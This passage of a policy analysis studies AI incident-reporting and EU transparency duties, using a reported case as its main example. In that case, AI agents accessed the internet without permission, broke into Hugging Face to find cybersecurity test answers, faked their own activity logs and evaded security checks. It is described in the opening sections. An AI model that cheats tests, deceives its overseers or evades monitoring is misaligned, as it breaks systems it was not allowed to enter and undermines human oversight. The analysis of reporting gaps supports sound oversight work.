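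The agents had a new board by 8 July. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

If the incident had been reportable, New York's and California's laws had both been in force, and both time limits had run from discovery, the deadline would have depended on what counts as discovery. In this table, the late-May observation is dated 31 May, and the announcement on 21 July counts as the report.

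| Moment of discovery | 72 hours end | 15 days end | Report on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden internet access, 31 May | 3 June | 15 June | Misses both limits |
| On-call staff trace the alert, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July | Misses both limits |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July | Misses both limits, the longer one by a day |
| An alert starts the full investigation, 19 July | 22 July | 3 August | Meets both limits |

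When the reporting period starts matters more than whether it lasts 72 hours or 15 days. Under California's 15-day limit, the same report could be 36 days late or 13 days early, depending on the start date. A developer would naturally choose the last date, when senior staff understood what had happened. A regulator might choose 27 June, when employees had already traced the behaviour to the agents.

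The report could have stalled at six points:

- **Noticing.** OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- **Recognising.** The team that saw the early signs in May apparently did not treat them as a major safety incident. This resembles the caseworkers who used a scoring tool for years without thinking of it as an algorithm.
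- **Passing it on.** On 5 July, the leaders of the response lacked information that another team had had since May and that on-call staff had found eight days earlier.
- **Classifying.** Lawyers have to decide whether the event meets the legal definition.
- **Writing.** Someone has to file the report.
- **Reading.** An official has to understand the report and have the power to do something about it.

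The first three delays happened inside OpenAI, but the fourth came from a legal question that would have been difficult for any lawyer. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth category requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

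In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. A Cal OES official said on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and evaded automated security checks. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. It is still hard to prove catastrophic risk from an event that injured nobody, though OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about the possibility of losing control.

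Under this definition, staff must therefore judge the risk before they file a report meant to help others judge it. On 27 June, nobody could have known whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, and an engineer who waited to be certain would not have reported it until after the break-in.

The report would have taken minutes to write. The statute, as published on CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same information, according to the list reproduced by IRMI. A developer could comply by writing two sentences about agents using a package service to communicate without permission, and leave out that another team had seen this a month before.

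A weekend can use up much of a 72-hour limit. The alert on 27 June came on a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were both Sundays. If staff had received the June alert at noon and waited until nine on Monday morning to consult a lawyer, 45 of the 72 hours would already have passed. The same wait would hardly matter under a 15-day limit, but that deadline, 12 July, would have fallen after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

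An earlier report might not have prevented the break-in, since Cal OES can't order a developer to stop an evaluation. Preparing the report might have helped more than sending it, because someone asked to list all the related events would have had a reason to find the team that saw the first signs in May.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. A drafter could similarly start the reporting period when staff can't rule out a serious incident, and require a brief notice first and a fuller report later. Arnold and Llerena also suggest this two-stage approach when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

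The full report should list every earlier alert and give the role of whoever decided not to act on it. Voluntary outside reviews may omit this information. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period that began a month after the first team noticed something wrong.

The EU's rules leave a different gap. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web pointed out that this duty applies to models placed on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, the Commission could argue that the duty applied.

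### Predictions and what would refute them

These predictions assume the laws don't change. The percentages are rough judgments. They cover the period to the end of 2027, except the last, which concerns the first Illinois audits.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a framework, and a system card or similar report with nearly every major model | 95% | More than one major release in ten has no such report a month later |
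| Mandatory reports reveal fewer serious incidents than companies' voluntary statements, victims and the press | 80% | State figures show more incidents than the public already knew about |
| When a report is late, most of the delay comes before the company decides that the incident qualifies | 75% | Investigators' timelines show that most of the delay came afterwards |
| Developers covered by both laws send California much the same report as New York, well within 15 days | 70% | The two states compare filings and find that California's usually arrive over a week later |
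| Most developers' frameworks contain fewer commitments that an outsider can check | 60% | Reviewers who don't know the dates count as many or more in the later versions |
| Illinois audits find breaches that no regulator or watchdog had made public | 65% | The first year's audits report none |

The first prediction is the safest because it will hold if developers simply keep publishing documents they already produce. The second rests mainly on the narrow definition of an incident, which in California's view excluded even the Hugging Face break-in. If the second prediction proves correct, that won't by itself show that developers are breaking the law.

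The prediction that developers will make weaker commitments is the least certain. They have a legal reason to promise less, but journalists would notice if they suddenly did so, and auditors may press for commitments they can test. A reviewer can check the prediction by counting promises that include a number, a deadline or a named test. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on what they disclose, could be a useful second measure, though a company can disclose a lot and still break its promises.

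The prediction about audits draws on experience with New York City's hiring law, under which state auditors found many problems that the city had missed. Frontier developers will probably prepare more carefully than employers did under that law, and they will choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois has standards for auditors' expertise and financial independence, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026), but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still prefer to word findings mildly.

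California may change the rules before anyone can test these predictions. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for state-set standards, mandatory independent oversight and wider incident reporting. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. If legislators adopt the recommendations, developers will have less freedom to choose their own promises, and many more events should become reportable. Reporting will still depend on on-call engineers recognising these events and telling the right person.

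## Predicting how organisations that deploy frontier AI will comply

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, but hospitals, councils, police forces and businesses of every size use AI systems in their work, which makes them deployers. The EU AI Act gives deployers several duties that depend on frontline staff. Most of these duties won't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators and researchers have time to make predictions and prepare tests.

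### The EU duties and their dates

The Act's most demanding rules for deployers cover high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing, hiring and welfare benefits. They also include AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules when it came into force on 27 July 2026, but left most of the notice duties unchanged.

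| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from | What the omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Weakened the duty |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 |
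| Label deepfakes and some public-interest text; tell people about emotion recognition | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
| Supply instructions for high-risk systems | Providers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Postponed by 16 or 12 months |
| Follow the instructions, oversee the system, keep logs, notify workers and affected people | Deployers | Same dates | Postponed by 16 or 12 months |
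| Explain individual decisions on request | Deployers | 2 August 2026 on paper | Left the date alone but postponed the rules it depends on |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties for high-risk systems. A benefits office using one would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell claimants when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Before using such a system on workers, an employer must also tell them and their representatives.

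Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type of system, so an employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 without taking on these duties if the provider had first sold it in November 2027 and never redesigned it. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. Providers have a reason to call each new version a minor update, much as New York police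 called new tools "enhancements" of old ones. That claim will be harder to defend if they replace the frontier model inside the product.

The literacy duty already applies, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. But employers must now only "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy among staff, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The reference site *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. An inspector can still give staff a comprehension test, but a poor result no longer shows by itself that the employer broke the law, so an employer might well comply by showing staff a training video that teaches them very little.

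Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that harmed them, and of the main elements of those decisions. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, notes that this covers decisions in which a human took part. The law firm Steptoe says the omnibus did not move the dates of duties it did not address, so this right has formally applied since August. But it covers systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a claimant who asked for an explanation today would probably have trouble enforcing the request.

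### Why deployers resemble police forces and hospitals

It is easy to notice when one of the few frontier developers hasn't published a safety framework, but missing disclosures from deployers are harder to notice because nobody has a full list of the organisations that use AI for a given purpose. The closest US compliance data have the same gap, since researchers studying New York City's hiring law couldn't tell which of the employers that disclosed nothing were subject to it.

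A deployer's staff also work under conditions like those in the police, casework and clinical studies. They use software that other people built and bought, they have a queue of cases, and the disclosure usually benefits someone else. An evaluator at a frontier developer is paid to look for a model's faults, but a housing officer who finds one still has their usual casework to finish.

Checking will probably be weak as well. National regulators will supervise most deployers, and the omnibus cites delays in setting up those regulators. If a country had 50,000 deployers and 20 inspectors who each visited 25 of them a year, the average deployer would be visited once every 100 years. Regulators will have to rely heavily on complaints, as New York City did under its hiring law.

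There are early signs of paper compliance. In an account published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, an adviser describes companies preparing for the deployer duties. Teams often offered an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, although they needed to show who reviews the system's output, when that person must step in and what happened when the system misbehaved. Most medium-sized companies had policies on keeping logs but often couldn't prove that these covered their AI systems. This is one adviser's impression, not a survey, but it fits what auditors found in New York's police policies.

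The comparison is weakest for large banks and hospital groups. They already have compliance departments and visits from regulators, so they should comply better than a small recruitment agency that uses the same software.

### AI tools that nobody approved

A hospital has to install a sepsis model before a ward can use it, but a nurse can open a general-purpose chatbot on her phone. The best evidence on how often staff do this comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey the University of Melbourne produced with the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

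*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises results showing that 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones, at 70 and 42 percent, so at least 12 percent used both. Some 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it.

Other surveys give very different figures. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten workers in a UK survey by Deloitte had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a poll by the software company PagerDuty in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools.

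| Survey | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | 61% | Avoiding revealing AI use |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | 44% | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policy |
| Deloitte, UK | Almost 10% | Using a tool that the employer has banned or would disapprove of |
| PagerDuty | About 66% | Secretly using banned tools |

The Deloitte and Melbourne figures may both be right. Pasting confidential data into an approved chatbot breaks a policy without involving a banned tool, and people who hide their AI use may not be breaking any rule. PagerDuty's result is much harder to reconcile with Deloitte's, since both are about banned or unwelcome tools. The Melbourne survey deserves the most weight because it is large and was led by academics, but all these figures depend on people admitting to misconduct.

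To someone checking compliance with a transparency requirement, whether the employer has the tool's logs matters more than whether it banned the tool. A council may allow staff to use a free chatbot and still have no record of what they did with it. The EU's log-keeping duty does not solve this problem, because it covers only logs the deployer controls.

Suppose a council sends 1,000 letters drafted with AI. Staff write 600 of them with an approved tool that adds a notice automatically, and 98 percent of those letters keep it. They write the other 400 with public chatbots and add a notice to a quarter of those letters. The council's audit, which covers only the approved tool, would find 98 percent compliance. The true rate would be (588 + 100) ÷ 1,000, or about 69 percent.

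None of these surveys looks specifically at police officers, caseworkers or clinicians. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, found that earlier work reveals little about how organisations manage unapproved AI in highly regulated sectors. Staff in these frontline jobs might be more careful because of confidentiality rules, or keener to save time because of heavy caseloads.

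Staff have reasons to hide AI use besides the loss of trust that follows admitting it. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that many of the workers in Deloitte's survey feared managers would conclude AI could do their jobs. A promise not to discipline people for declaring AI use would do little to ease that fear. An employer would also have to promise not to use the declarations to decide which jobs to cut, and staff might not believe that promise.

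Some workers rely on AI too heavily to give it up when their employer bans it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI. Three participants used it anyway on their personal laptops. One described needing it in meetings, where finding a chat message by keyboard would keep colleagues waiting. Another, who sometimes had colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" when the AI use seemed responsible and improved the work. These are only a few people in one occupation, but they show how a ban can move AI use onto devices the employer can't inspect, with a supervisor's tacit consent. An agency that bans public chatbots should first find out who depends on them and offer those people an approved tool that does the same job.

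### One tool with many uses

A document about a sepsis model can describe one prediction and one group of patients. A council's general-purpose assistant might correct spelling, translate letters and summarise a claimant's history, and it won't be equally reliable at each task. Suppose it handles 900 spelling checks with 98 percent accuracy and 100 claim summaries with 80 percent accuracy. The council could truthfully publish an overall accuracy of about 96 percent, even though a fifth of the summaries were wrong.

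The developer can't supply the figure for claim summaries, because it doesn't have the council's files. System cards mostly cover a model's general abilities and its most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. A caseworker who read all of one might not learn whether the model confuses two tenants with the same surname.

No published study appears to have measured how many deployers read system cards or usage policies (the developer's terms on what customers may do with a model). The nearest evidence is that US public bodies using the GovAI FactSheet often relied on security certificates instead. Deployers of frontier models will probably behave similarly, with a few specialists at large organisations reading the documents closely and most other buyers relying on the developer's reputation.

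Deployers have a strong legal reason to read the usage policy, although many may not be aware of that reason. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's much heavier duties. A council could do this by telling staff to use a chatbot to assess who qualifies for benefits. The amended article requires the original provider to supply the new one with technical documents and information about known limitations and failures. But the original provider is exempt if it "has clearly specified" that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one.

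A single sentence in the usage policy might therefore leave the council with all the duties of a provider and no right to the documents it needs to meet them. Developers have an obvious reason to include that sentence. A council that reads the policy before buying is still at risk, because a caseworker may later start using the assistant to assess claims without telling anyone. The council should list the tasks for which staff may use the assistant and check a sample of its logs for other uses. It would learn more this way than by asking staff to confirm that they have read the policy.

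### Agents that act when nobody is present

An AI agent can send emails, make bookings or negotiate with little supervision, so there may be no member of staff to tell the other person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for this disclosure. An agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be doing so. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

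With this approach, staff don't have to remember a notice, but whether one is required depends on what they do with the agent's messages. The notice duty doesn't apply when a customer service worker uses AI to help write a reply, or when a person has properly reviewed and sent an AI-generated message. The European Commission warns that the "mere possibility" of human review is not enough, so an employer can't avoid the notice just by giving staff a button to stop the agent.

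Employers will still be tempted to have someone click "approve" and treat the message as a human one. Suppose a housing officer approves 300 of an AI agent's emails a day. Spending a minute on each would take five hours. If the log shows that the officer spent 20 minutes on them, an average of four seconds each, the tenants should have received a notice. The inspector needs a record of how long each email was open, as with AI-drafted messages to patients.

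Recipients may also have trouble telling who is acting. If an agent sends email from a caseworker's account, her name appears at the top, and a notice at the bottom may not correct the impression that she wrote it. When one agent passes a request to another that then phones a tenant, the request needs to identify whose authority the second agent has. The guidelines cover agents that reach people through other agents, but exclude exchanges between AI systems whose outputs never reach a person. A housing department could let its agent settle a repair date with a contractor's agent without either giving a notice. The department would still need its own record of the agreement in case the repair went wrong.

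### Predictions by type of duty

The percentages are rough judgments and assume that legislators don't change the dates again. The first two predictions are for the end of 2027, and the others are for the end of 2028, a year after the Annex III rules start.

| Type of duty | Prediction | Confidence | Weakest link | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic notices | At least 90% of large EU organisations' public chatbots show a notice in the first exchange | 80% | Agents that write through a staff member's account | Contact 200 randomly chosen services and save the first exchange |
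| Staff declarations | Where staff must add the notice themselves, at least a third of documents drafted in a logged tool lack it | 65% | The choice to declare, which staff make alone | Compare the tool's logs with the finished documents |
| Documents passed down from developers | Most deployers of high-risk systems can produce the instructions, but under a quarter of frontline users have opened them | 80% | The step from the purchasing team to the user | Ask for the instructions, then count the users who opened them |
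| Reasons given to affected people | At least a fifth of letters give a reason that the file or a rerun of the tool contradicts | 60% | Staff who don't know why the tool produced its output | Check each reason against the file, then change that fact and rerun the tool |

Compliance should be highest for automatic notices because a provider can add one to its product and cover thousands of deployers at once. Axon's footer on police reports worked similarly, although officers could delete it. National regulators' enforcement powers started on 2 August, according to the European Commission (2026). Four months later, no regulator or researcher appears to have published a compliance rate, so this prediction is based on how the duty works, not on measured compliance. The providers most likely to fail to comply are organisations that built their own chatbot and don't realise that this makes them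 a provider.

The prediction about staff declarations mostly concerns employers' own policies and laws like California's police rule. EU law requires little of staff. The Commission's guidelines treat the employer, not each employee, as the deployer, and a published text on a matter of public interest needs no AI label if someone has reviewed it and an editor takes responsibility for it. The prediction draws on the Melbourne survey, police supervisors' failure to recognise AI-assisted reports, and the freelancers studied by Hwang and colleagues, who mostly waited for clients to ask. A signature and the threat of discipline could make officers more candid than office workers, so the confidence is only 65 percent. The test covers only logged tools, and staff probably declare their use of public chatbots less often.

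An employer can comply with requirements for developers' documents by storing the files, without busy staff having to read them. The American regulator's experience with clinical AI labels suggests the same, though it never measured how many clinicians opened them. The prediction that few users will open these documents would fail if providers put the instructions inside the tool and made users page through them before the first case. Users can open a document without reading it, so inspectors should also ask the purchasing team for one decision that the document changed, such as ruling out a particular use.

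Compliance is hardest to predict for letters explaining decisions, because no authority has yet enforced the right to an explanation. These letters also have more readers with a reason to check them than the other documents do, since a claimant who has lost a benefit may take the letter to a lawyer or an advice charity. But claimants have to ask for the explanation first, and few will if they overlook the notice that AI was involved. Caseworkers may also write stock reasons, as the New York police and the US Justice Department did in their published records.

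Generative AI makes stock reasons harder to catch. A text search will find one paragraph copied into hundreds of notices, but a chatbot can write hundreds of different paragraphs that are just as empty. It can also invent a specific and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. The auditor therefore has to test whether the stated reason affected the result. If a letter gives a missing payslip as the reason the tool recommended refusal, the auditor can add a payslip to a copy of the file and run the tool again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the letter is either wrong or omits a second ground for refusal. Since a chatbot may give different answers to the same file, the auditor should run the tool perhaps twenty times on each file and compare how often it recommends refusal. An agency can allow this test only if it has kept the version of the model that it used for the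 decision, so its purchase contract should provide for keeping that version.
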